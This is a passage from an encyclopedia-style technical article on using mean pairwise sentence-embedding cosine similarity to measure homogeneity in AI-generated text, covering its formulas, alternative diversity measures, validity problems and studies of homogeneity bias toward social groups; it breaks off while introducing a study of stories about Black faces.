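# Sentence-embedding cosine similarity as a measure of homogeneity in generated text and in comparisons between social groups

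## What the measure is and what it is used to claim

Sentence-embedding cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. A researcher uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then treats the lists as vectors and calculates how closely their directions match. Researchers average the result over every pair of texts in a collection to measure its homogeneity, or how uniform the collection is. They apply this measure mostly to text written by AI systems. Some have used it to argue that AI makes writing more uniform, and others to argue that language models portray certain social groups, such as ethnic minorities, as less varied than other groups. The second argument borrows a good deal from social psychology, where researchers have studied how varied people perceive groups to be since long before language models existed.

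### From a sentence to a number

Consider three sentences:

- The teacher walked home in the rain.
- It was raining when the teacher walked home.
- The bank raised its interest rates.

A reader can see that the first two report the same event and the third is unrelated. A computer needs numbers to draw the same distinction. An encoder is a language model that converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector for a whole text is called its sentence embedding, even if the text has several sentences. The standard size of BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers per text. The numbers are unlabeled, and researchers work with the position of one vector relative to another.

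The encoder is a different model from the generator, the language model whose writing is under study. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, for example, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write the texts and used BERT to encode them. They describe embeddings as holding both semantic and syntactic information. Two texts can therefore have similar embeddings because they have similar meanings, similar sentence structures, or both.

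To compare two embeddings, picture each as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between arrows *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in *u* by the number in the same position in *v* and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

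Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text and gave the three sentences the invented vectors (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine between the two sentences about the teacher is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The cosine between the first sentence and the one about the bank is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, and for the remaining pair it is (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28. The average over the three pairs, about 0.41, is the mean pairwise cosine (H). Researchers take a higher H to mean that the set is more homogeneous. Real encoders seldom separate texts this clearly, and some give even unrelated sentences a high cosine.

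### Two claims that rest on the score

One claim is that writing produced with or by language models is more homogeneous. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on variation in model output, collects the evidence. Anderson and colleagues reported that people who brainstorm with a language model come up with ideas more like one another's. Padmakumar and He found less variety of meaning in essays that people wrote with models trained on human preferences than in essays written with untuned base models. Moon and colleagues found that as a collection of essays grows, the contribution of each additional essay shrinks faster for model-written essays than for human ones. Jiang and colleagues reported convergence both among repeated answers from one model and among answers from models trained independently by different developers. These studies do not all use the same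 measure, and mean pairwise cosine is one popular choice among several.

The other claim is that generators tend to portray members of some social groups as more alike than members of others, which is called homogeneity bias. Lee and colleagues reported it for ChatGPT, whose texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans had higher cosine similarity than its texts about White Americans. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) lists homogeneity bias as a separate topic, alongside biased character descriptions and biased story themes.

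Bias researchers used cosine similarity before they used it to study homogeneity. Lin and Li describe the Word Embedding Association Test, in which researchers compute the cosine between the vectors of a group word and an attribute word, for instance to see whether "woman" is closer to "nurse" than to "surgeon". A later version extends the test to sentences. These tests measure which traits are associated with which group, whereas homogeneity bias concerns how similar the texts about a group are to one another, whatever traits they mention. A generator could therefore show homogeneity bias even if it described every member of a group in flattering terms.

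Showing that AI flattens writing requires comparing AI-assisted text with ordinary human text, whereas showing homogeneity bias requires comparing social groups within the output of a single generator. The overall level of H hardly matters for homogeneity bias. A generator that writes the same story about everyone has a very high H and no homogeneity bias, but one that writes varied stories can have a large bias.

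### Where the idea of homogeneity bias comes from

Psychologists use the term "perceived variability" for how heterogeneous people think a group is, and Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) count more than 200 empirical studies of it. The best-known finding, the out-group homogeneity effect, is that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Quattrone and Jones described it in 1980 while studying how readily people generalise from one member to a whole group. Park and Judd documented it for men and women in 1990, and other researchers have found it between young and old people and between engineering and business students.

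Park and Rothbart proposed an early explanation based on what people store in memory. People judge an out-group mainly from information about the group as a whole, they argued, but when judging their own group, people also draw on what they know about individual members, including themselves, who differ from one another.

People who see a group as uniform rely more on stereotypes when they judge its individual members, and Chappe and Brauer (2008) add that a group seen this way is more likely to suffer discrimination.

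In the 1990s several psychologists argued that the effect depends on a group's status. Lorenzi-Cioldi used a memory task in which participants hear a discussion and later try to recall who said what. Mixing up two members of the same group suggests that a participant doesn't tell them apart. High-status participants mixed up out-group members more often than members of their own group, but low-status participants did not. In a 1998 review, Lorenzi-Cioldi attributed this to a shared social norm of treating high-status people as individuals. If that is right, everyone, including people in low-status groups, sees members of those groups as more alike.

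Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, tested this explanation against the possibilities that the perceiver's own power shapes the perception and that powerful people really do behave more variably. Eighty students took part in groups of eight, and the experimenters randomly assigned four in each group to be "judges" and four to be "workers", whose pay the judges could raise. All eight introduced themselves and then rated everyone present on traits such as "creative" and "stubborn". The workers spread their ratings of the judges more widely than their ratings of one another, with an average standard deviation of 1.15 against 0.90. The judges' ratings showed no reliable difference in spread between judges and workers.

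Then 78 other students watched the videotapes. Some knew which group had held power and some did not, but both sets of viewers rated the judges as more varied. Viewers who did not know could hardly have been applying a norm about powerful people, so Guinote and colleagues concluded that power had changed the behaviour itself. But uninformed viewers also leaned towards rating the judges as better supervisors, which weakens the inference because it suggests that some of the power difference was visible on the tapes.

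Lee and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that humans in general see subordinate groups as more homogeneous. It only partly supports that claim, because the people in power did not see the difference, and those who did may have been right that it existed.

Other findings fit the status account worse. *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd, Park and colleagues, 1995) surveyed African American and White American students. The African American students saw the other group as more homogeneous than their own, and the White students did not, the opposite of what one would expect from Lorenzi-Cioldi's work.

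Brauer (2001), in *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, argued that studies with only two groups cannot show whether the out-group effect is stronger in one of them. If men rate women as more alike than men, while women rate the two groups as equally varied, it may be that only men are biased. But it may also be that everyone believes men are more varied and both sexes show the out-group effect, in which case the two tendencies add up for men and cancel for women. Both explanations predict the same ratings. Brauer therefore recruited doctors, lawyers, hairdressers and waiters, two high-status occupations and two low-status ones. All four groups showed the out-group effect, and the results did not support the idea that it is stronger in high-status groups. There is more support for an uneven effect in the evidence on group size. Guinote and colleagues cite a 1989 meta-analysis by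 Mullen and Hu, which found that the smaller people's own group was, the more they tended to see the out-group as varied relative to it.

The dispute matters for the claim about language models because that claim depends on the contested part of the psychology, a general human tendency to see low-status groups as more alike. Such a tendency would directly yield a prediction about a model's output. The out-group effect yields one only with a further assumption about whose viewpoint dominates the training text, because a model does not itself belong to a racial or gender group.

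Rubin and Badea's 2012 review, *They're All the Same!. . . but for Several Different Reasons*, identifies four influences on how varied people think a group is: its actual variability, whether the perceiver belongs to it, its social position, and its average standing on the trait in question. A gap in portrayed variety may therefore reflect a real difference between groups. To call it a distortion, a researcher needs some idea of how varied the groups actually are, or an argument that a generator should portray them as equally varied regardless.

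### What psychologists measured, and what the cosine resembles

Psychologists have measured how uniform a group seems in several ways. The most direct is to ask people how similar they perceive its members to be. Guinote and colleagues asked participants to rate on a nine-point scale how similar the judges were to each other, and then how similar the workers were.

Perceived spread, or dispersion, is measured one trait at a time. In Judd and colleagues' version, participants marked where the highest and lowest members of a group would fall on a trait, and a wider gap counted as more variety.

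To measure stereotype endorsement, researchers ask participants to estimate the percentage of a group's members who have an attribute that fits the stereotype and the percentage who have one that contradicts it, then subtract the second figure from the first. Someone who thinks 80% of engineering students are orderly and 20% are impulsive gets a score of 60.

Measures of perceived group homogeneity need not agree. Judd and colleagues note that stereotype endorsement and perceived spread can be quite unrelated under some conditions. For example, a person may think a group is very athletic on average and also think its members vary widely in athletic ability. In the videotape study, the viewers' trait ratings showed more variety among the judges, but their answers to the direct question about similarity showed no reliable difference. The choice of measure matters enough in this field that Boldry,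 Gaertner and Quinn devoted a meta-analysis to it, *Measuring the Measures*.

Lee and colleagues liken their cosine score to perceived similarity. They liken an earlier method by Cheng and colleagues, which measures how much a model's descriptions focus on a group's defining characteristics, to stereotype endorsement. The first analogy is reasonable, since neither the nine-point question about perceived similarity nor the cosine names a trait on which to compare people. But participants answering the question are thinking about people, whereas the cosine compares texts. The encoder's training determines which features of a text count towards similarity, and these may include details unrelated to the person described, such as the weather in a story.

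### Three things "homogeneity" can mean

A set of texts can be uniform in its ideas, its wording, or its portrayal of a group's members. Everyday speech and some of the research do not distinguish between these kinds of uniformity.

Ideas can repeat while the wording changes. Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues on model-written stories that differ in vocabulary but reuse the same plot elements. The reverse also happens, as it would if a hundred stories all opened in "a bustling city" and closed on a note of hope but had unrelated plots.

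The image that texts give of a group is separate from their ideas and their wording. A story about a wedding and another about a shipwreck may have hardly a phrase in common, yet both may portray their Asian American heroine as a dutiful and brilliant student. A group can also seem varied in two stories with nearly the same wording, if they are built on one template but the first is about a burglar and the second about a judge.

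In psychology, homogeneity bias concerns the image of a group. The claim that AI flattens writing is usually about ideas and sometimes about wording. Researchers use the same cosine measure for all three, and the most convincing examples do little to separate them. In the highest-scoring pair that Lee and colleagues print from their stories about African American men, both sentences begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and go on to describe a compassionate man who overcomes stereotypes. The two sentences are alike in image, ideas and wording, so the pair cannot show which kind of likeness produced the score.

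### Validity and invariance

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach urged computer scientists to adopt the social-science practice of distinguishing a concept from the number used to measure it and justifying the link between the two.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept its users say it measures. A vocabulary test in very small print, for example, partly measures eyesight. A cosine score offered as evidence about how a group is portrayed might largely reflect shared wording, a shared topic or the length of the texts.

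Measurement invariance means that an instrument works the same way for every group it compares. A mathematics exam with long word problems in English violates it if recent immigrants get lower marks than native speakers who know the same amount of mathematics. Cosine similarity is invariant if equally varied sets of texts about two groups get equal scores. An instrument can be fairly valid within each group and still not be invariant. If an encoder places texts that contain the word "Hispanic" closer together than texts that contain the word "White", then equally varied sets of stories containing each word will get different scores, and the difference will look like homogeneity bias in the generator.

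## From a set of texts to one number

Before averaging the cosines of *n* texts, a researcher divides each embedding by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. This changes no cosine, because a cosine depends only on direction, but it simplifies the arithmetic. The bottom of the cosine fraction becomes 1 × 1, so the cosine of two texts is just the dot product of their vectors. If *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the scaled vectors, then

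H = [ Σ *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ ] / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summing over all *i* ≠ *j*

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is *n*(*n* − 1), twice the number of pairs. The formula leaves out the cosine of each text with itself, which is always 1.

### Three ways to write the same score

A set of 100 texts has 4,950 pairs, and a set of 10,000 has almost 50 million. Fortunately nobody has to go through them one by one. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, a study of political comments on Reddit, use a shortcut based on *s*, the sum of all the vectors. Multiplying out *s* · *s* gives the dot product of every vector with every vector, itself included. The *n* products of a vector with itself each equal 1, so

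*s* · *s* = *n* + Σ *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ, summing over all *i* ≠ *j*

Subtracting *n* and dividing by *n*(*n* − 1) gives

H = (*s* · *s* − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

A computer only has to add up the vectors once, so Liu and Shu could calculate exact scores for a corpus of 6.06 million comments.

The shortcut also gives H a geometric meaning. Dividing *s* by *n* gives the mean vector *m*, or centroid, the average position of the set. Its squared length is

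‖*m*‖² = H + (1 − H) / *n*

With 100 texts and an H of 0.5, the last term is only 0.005, so for a large set H is very nearly the squared length of the mean vector. The mean vector is longer when the embeddings point in similar directions, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Any component that all the embeddings share also lengthens the mean vector and raises H, even if it has nothing to do with what the texts mean.

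H cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1), because *s* · *s* cannot be negative. For 100 texts, this minimum is about −0.01. Although two texts can have a cosine of −1, the average over a large set cannot be strongly negative, so in practice H ranges from about 0 to 1.

The third way to write the score uses distances. The squared distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 is

‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)

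so a cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance. Averaging over all pairs, H equals 1 minus half the mean squared distance between texts.

For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 60 and 90 degrees are separated by angles of 60, 90 and 30 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.5, 0 and 0.866, so their average is H = 1.366 / 3 = 0.455. The sum of the vectors gives the same result. In coordinates, they are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0, 1), and they add up to *s* = (1.5, 1.866), so *s* · *s* = 2.25 + 3.482 = 5.732 and H = (5.732 − 3) / 6 = 0.455. The squared distances between the vectors are 1, 2 and 0.268, with a mean of 1.089, and 1 minus half of that mean is also 0.455. The squared length of the mean vector is 0.637, well above H, because with only three texts the term (1 − H) / *n* is still 0.182.

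### What one average leaves out

H depends only on the number of texts and the length of one vector, so sets of texts whose embeddings are arranged very differently can have the same score.

Very different sets of texts can have the same mean pairwise cosine, H. Suppose a generator writes 100 stories about members of some group, and 90 express one idea while 10 express an unrelated one. For simplicity, let stories with the same idea have a cosine of 1 and stories with different ideas a cosine of 0. Then 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs score 1 and the rest score 0, so H is 0.818. H is also 0.818 for a set of 100 stories in which no two are the same and every pair has a cosine of 0.818. A reader would probably say that the first set repeats one idea with a few exceptions, while the second contains 100 different stories on a common theme.

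Models can produce something close to the lopsided set in practice. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the convergence between models that Jiang and colleagues had reported. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. The rest compared it to a pickpocket, a weaver, a sculptor or something rarer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a mean cosine near 0.8 could equally come from a pool like this one or from a pool of mild rephrasings.

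The score also becomes less sensitive as a set gets more varied. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates this weakness of average similarity with sets of colored shapes. If a large set contains *k* unrelated ideas in equal numbers, about one pair in *k* shares an idea, so H is roughly 1/*k*. Doubling the number of ideas from 2 to 4 lowers H from 0.5 to 0.25, but doubling it from 50 to 100 lowers H only from 0.02 to 0.01. The same difference in H can therefore correspond to a small or a large difference in variety.

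### Other measures from the same vectors

Researchers can calculate other measures of variety from the same embeddings. Some of these are H in another form, and others provide information that H does not.

Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) is the average dissimilarity between texts, where dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine. Unlike H, it includes the pairing of each text with itself. Schaeffer and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1

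Q = 1 − ‖*m*‖²

and that H = 1 − Q × *n* / (*n* − 1). Q therefore registers the same thing as H with the direction reversed: how tightly the whole set is packed.

Distance to the group centroid is the distance from each text to the mean vector. The average of the squared distances is exactly Q, so it adds no information, but the individual distances show whether a few texts differ sharply from the rest. In the lopsided set, each of the 90 similar stories has a squared distance of 0.02, and each of the 10 exceptions has a squared distance of 1.62. In the even set, every story has a squared distance of 0.18, which is also the average in the lopsided set. Since every text pulls the centroid slightly towards itself, Liu and Shu leave a text out of the centroid when they measure its distance.

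The Vendi score is an effective number of unrelated texts. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where an effective number of species takes account of how common each species is. The calculation starts from an *n* × *n* table of the cosines between all texts, divided by *n*. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, give the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so one can treat them like the proportions of species in a forest and compute

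Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the texts have the same embedding and *n* if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other. The lopsided set has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of about 1.4. The even set has one eigenvalue of 0.82, for the direction that all its texts share, and 99 of about 0.0018, which give a score of about 3.7.

The gap between the two sets' scores depends on how much weight rare directions get. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order, which sets that weight. At order 0, the score counts the directions in use, which gives 2 for the lopsided set and 100 for the even one. At order 2, where common directions dominate, the scores are about 1.2 and 1.5.

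Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in signal processing in 2007, uses the same exponential formula. Friedman and Dieng note that the Vendi score is the effective rank of the table of cosines. Schaeffer and colleagues compute the effective rank after subtracting the centroid from every vector, which leaves only the differences between texts. The result is 1 for the lopsided set, where those differences all lie along the line between the two ideas, and 99 for the even set, where they spread equally over 99 directions.

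| Measure | Lopsided set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine (H) | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mean squared distance to centroid | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Effective rank after subtracting the centroid | 1 | 99 |

The large gap in the last row shows why effective rank is a poor replacement for H. Effective rank measures how many directions the differences take, regardless of their size. If every story in the even set moved nine-tenths of the way to the centroid, the stories would be nearly identical, but the effective rank would still be 99. Schaeffer and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when comparing metaphors on twelve topics. Within a single model, answers about time had the highest mean cosine, 0.854, but also the second-highest effective rank. Most answers were close to the river metaphor, but the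 small differences among them pointed in many directions.

### Tests of the measures

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, proposed that any measure of diversity should increase when the distance between two items increases, increase when a duplicate is replaced with something new, and change only slightly when the distances change slightly. Average distance fails the second requirement. With 16 points in a unit square, placing four points at each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them evenly over the square gives 0.71. Similarly, four very different stories repeated four times each can score as more varied than 16 distinct stories that differ moderately.

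The Vendi score can also fall when vectors move further apart. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, three vectors lie on a circle, and moving an outer one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Replacing a vector with its opposite leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so two vectors more than 90 degrees apart count as more alike the further they separate. None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for large sets.

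Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance (1 − H) did worse than the Vendi score on all three properties, and worse than graph entropy, a measure of how evenly each text's distances to the others are distributed. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance.

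That advice is rather strong for the evidence. Mean pairwise distance was a reasonable guide to both the number of topics and their evenness with one alternative encoder, and a good guide to evenness alone with another. In part of the test, the average also has little room to change, because the proportion of pairs that share a topic falls only from about 10% to 2% as the number of topics rises from 10 to 50. Stories written from a single prompt about one social group are also very different from encyclopedia sentences on 50 topics. Still, the test gives good reason to report a second measure alongside H.

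H has an advantage when groups have unequal numbers of texts. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 language models with only about three human answers per prompt. H averages over pairs of different texts, so its expected value does not depend on the number of texts, although a score from three texts is much less precise. Rao's Q and the Vendi score do depend on that number. The human answers' mean cosine of 0.657 corresponds to a Q of 0.229 for three answers and 0.336 for 50, and the Vendi score of three answers cannot exceed 3. With either measure, a group could look more homogeneous simply because the researcher collected fewer texts about it, unless the researcher first draws an equal number of texts for each group.

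### Within a group and between groups

For two groups of texts, A and B, pairs from the same group give the within-group similarities, H(A) and H(B), and pairs with one text from each group give the between-group similarity, H(A, B). Davey and colleagues report both kinds of similarity, treating each model as a group. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models. Switching models would therefore give more varied answers than asking one model again.

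The two kinds of similarity combine into the squared distance between the group centroids, which Liu and Shu calculate as

D = H(A) + H(B) − 2H(A, B)

If we picture each group as a cloud of points, H(A) and H(B) measure how tight each cloud is, and D measures how far apart the clouds are.

Homogeneity bias is a difference between groups in how similar the texts about each group are to one another. Suppose the stories about A have a mean cosine of 0.8 among themselves, and so do the stories about B. If H(A, B) is also 0.8, then D is 0, and the generator writes the same kind of story about both groups. If H(A, B) is 0.3, then D is 1.0, and the stories about A are very unlike the stories about B. The generator may then be stereotyping, for example by making every A a doctor and every B a thief. But there is no homogeneity bias in either case, because the stories about A are exactly as similar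 to one another as the stories about B are.

In Liu and Shu's data from the forum r/AskConservatives, D between left-wing and right-wing users' comments of similar length fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. The two groups' centroids had moved closer together, meaning that their average comments had become more alike. That result alone doesn't show whether either group had become more uniform.

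Studies of social groups use both kinds of comparison and sometimes call both "diversity". *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) measures how much the completions for different social groups overlap, using Jaccard similarity, the share of items that two collections have in common. A high value means that different groups have many of the same completions, but it does not measure how varied the completions for any one group are.

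Other studies measure homogeneity separately from related questions. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) measures variety within a group by how unpredictable its word associations are, and separation between groups by how accurately a language model can sort the associations by group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) examines whether a model's answers in the voice of a group resemble what members of that group write or what outsiders write when imitating them. It examines homogeneity separately, and reports that the models' answers are less diverse than human ones.

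The score also depends on how the texts are grouped. Schaeffer and colleagues use an identity from ecology: if several subgroups contribute equal numbers of texts, the Q of the pooled set is the average Q within the subgroups plus the variance between their centroids. For metaphors about time, the average Q within one model was 0.144 and the Q of all 15 models' pooled answers was 0.301, so slightly more than half of the pooled variety came from differences between models. The corresponding H is 0.854 within a model and about 0.70 for the pool. Similarly, if a set of stories about one ethnic group covers men and women while a set about another covers only men, the first set may have a lower H even if the generator varies its stories about each gender equally.

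### Raw and standardized scores

Researchers often standardize cosine scores before comparing them, by subtracting an overall mean and dividing by a standard deviation. This helps because encoders differ greatly in the range of cosines they produce, so a gap of 0.01 may be large for one encoder and trivial for another. Applying the same conversion to all groups doesn't change their order.

Standardizing cosine similarities removes their original level. A standardized score of 0 means average similarity for that data set, which could be a cosine of 0.2 or 0.95. The same gap of 0.2 standard deviations can come from group means of 0.952 and 0.950 with a standard deviation of 0.01, or from means of 0.54 and 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

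The size of a standardized difference also depends on which standard deviation the researcher divides by. Averages vary less than the individual cosines behind them, so dividing by the standard deviation of averages gives a much larger number. Liu and Shu found that after December 2022, relative to earlier trends, similarity rose more among right-wing users' comments than among left-wing users' comments, a difference they attribute mostly to comment length. With the DeBERTa encoder, the raw difference was 0.0089, or 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly averages. With BGE, the raw difference was larger, 0.0151, but the standardized one was smaller, 2.63. Which encoder shows the bigger effect therefore depends on the unit, and neither unit measures how different the comments would seem to a person.

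Min-max scaling removes even more, because it sets the lowest group to 0 and the highest to 1. Mean cosines of 0.950, 0.951 and 0.952 become 0, 0.5 and 1, as would 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) applies this scaling, separately for each model, to the semantic diversity of the self-descriptions that models write for different demographic personas. On that scale, nonbinary personas have low diversity and male personas are among the most diverse. The study presents the scaled values as a relative ranking of the groups. They can support only a ranking, since the lowest and highest groups are always a full point apart, however small the original difference was.

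## How the score has been used to compare social groups

Many comparisons of social groups by mean pairwise cosine follow a design that Lee and colleagues introduced in their 2024 study of ChatGPT.

### The founding study

Lee and colleagues compared eight groups: African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They combined each group with 13 text formats, such as a biography, a social media profile or a horror story, to make 104 prompts, each asking for a 30-word text. They sent each prompt 500 times to gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered to developers in July 2023, because pilot runs with 10 or 100 texts had given unstable results. Fifty of the 52,000 requests produced refusals, mostly for horror stories, and the researchers replaced those texts with new ones. The findings describe a model that OpenAI has long since superseded.

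The researchers encoded the texts with BERT, taking the vectors from the second-to-last of its twelve layers. They compared each text only with others from the same prompt. For example, they compared a horror story about a Hispanic woman only with other horror stories about Hispanic women. The 500 texts from one prompt form 124,750 pairs. The whole study produced almost 13 million cosines, which the researchers then standardized.

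Lee and colleagues estimated the gaps between groups with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that here gave each text format its own baseline. Some formats produce more uniform texts than others whatever the group, as with self-introductions, which tend to share a structure. The model assumes that the gap between two groups is the same in every format. They pre-registered the analysis by recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most favorable one.

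Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans scored 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations higher than texts about White Americans. Texts about women scored 0.037 higher than texts about men. The race gaps were in the same direction in all seven encoder settings the researchers tried and persisted among texts on the same topic.

These figures come from simplified models that include only race or only gender, which the researchers added later to make the results easier to read. The pre-registered model allows the gender gap to differ by race. In that model, texts about Hispanic women scored 0.12 higher than texts about Hispanic men. The gender gap was about 0.01 among African and Asian Americans, and there was none among White Americans. With this encoder, the finding that ChatGPT portrayed women as more homogeneous therefore comes mostly from the texts about Hispanic women.

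### How large the gaps are

If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

Text format had a much larger effect than race. It explained about a third of the variance in the scores, whereas accounting for race reduced the unexplained variance only from 0.71 to 0.69.

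Lee and colleagues report the raw cosines for ten random pairs of stories about White American men. These range from 0.81 to 0.91, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If that spread is typical, the gap of 0.33 standard deviations is a difference of roughly 0.01 in raw cosine.

Summaries of the study tend to leave out the sizes of these gaps. The blog post *Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, by the study's first author, Messi Lee, reports that ChatGPT's stories about minorities and women were more similar than its stories about White Americans and men, but does not mention that the gap for African Americans was about nine times the gap for women. The post adds that the pattern held even when the researchers asked for diverse, non-stereotypical stories. In the study, the researchers gave a narrower instruction, telling ChatGPT not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity.

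Lee and colleagues speculate about two possible causes, both in the training data. The data may contain less text about some groups, or it may describe those groups mainly in terms of a few stereotypical traits. The researchers propose training two otherwise identical models, one on text that covers the groups equally and one on text that does not, and comparing the results.

### What the example pairs establish

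Lee and colleagues support the measure by showing pairs of texts with their scores and arguing that the high-scoring pairs look more alike. This argument relies on face validity, meaning that the measure appears right on inspection.

The most similar pair of stories about African American men, the two that begin "In a world divided by prejudice", scored 1.57 standard deviations above the overall mean. The least similar pair scored 4.98 standard deviations below it. In one story from that pair, a man feels "the weight of history on his shoulders" and steps forward to redefine his legacy. In the other, an African American man wakes up in a world where color no longer matters. The plots and wording differ, but both stories are about a hero defined by his race and the hope of a better future. A reader might well say that they portray Black men in the same way.

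These two pairs have the highest and lowest scores of 124,750, and they show that a very large difference in score can go with a visible difference between texts. The claim about groups depends on much smaller differences near the middle of the range, where the examples are less convincing. In the list of ten random pairs, the highest-scoring pair (0.908) consists of a story about a privileged man who becomes an ally for social justice and one about a young man who faces adversity and embraces diversity. The second-lowest (0.842) consists of a story about a man who embraces diversity in a bustling city and one about a man who reflects on his privilege and resolves to fight inequality. Lee and colleagues describe a steady loss of shared meaning down the list, but they judged this themselves while looking at the scores. Each set of examples also covers a single group, so it cannot show whether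 equally varied texts about different groups would get equal scores.

Of the 20 stories about White American men in the random pairs, seven mention privilege, and many of the others are about prejudice or diversity. English speakers often leave "White" unsaid, and the explicit label seems to have led ChatGPT to write about race itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which linguists discuss as markedness. They argue that the label probably made the stories about White Americans more alike, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since every prompt named a race.

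### Changing the sampling settings

A generator chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and users can adjust the randomness with two settings, temperature and top p. At a temperature of 0, the generator almost always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Top p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, so a lower value makes the output more predictable.

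Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tested whether the gaps depend on these settings. Despite the title, the study generated its text with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Lee replaced the written labels with computer-generated faces, which avoids the markedness problem because the prompt names no race. The faces came from a database that contains several versions of each face, altered to look like members of different races. Lee used a Black and a White version of 15 men and 15 women. At every setting, the model wrote 50 stories of about 50 words for each of the 60 images. The encoder was all-mpnet-base-v2, a Sentence-BERT model that its developers trained to give texts with similar meanings a high cosine similarity.

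| Setting | Black minus White | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated separately at each setting. In 19 of the 20 comparisons, stories about Black people or women were more alike, and Lee concludes that the bias is generally robust. However, all 20 comparisons use the same 60 faces, so they are not independent.

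The gender gap is fairly steady, but the race gap changes in ways that are hard to explain by how random the output is. Lowering either temperature or top p makes the output more predictable, yet the race gap was largest at the lowest temperature and smallest at the lowest top p. One reason may be that a very predictable generator writes much the same story each time it is given the same face. Differences between pairs of faces made up about 67% of the variance in scores at temperature 0, compared with 8% at the default. When the output is very predictable, the gap depends heavily on what the generator happened to write about 15 faces of each kind.

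Lee varied one setting at a time, so the two default rows should describe the same setup. They give identical gender gaps but race gaps of 0.25 and 0.16. The difference of 0.09 between the two runs is about 50 times the standard error of 0.0018 reported for each figure.

### Stories about Black faces

*Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024) examines whether models write less varied stories about Black people whose features are more typical of the group. The study used computer-generated images of ten men and ten women, with two versions of each person. Human raters had judged one version to look more Black than the other. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2 each wrote 50 stories per image.

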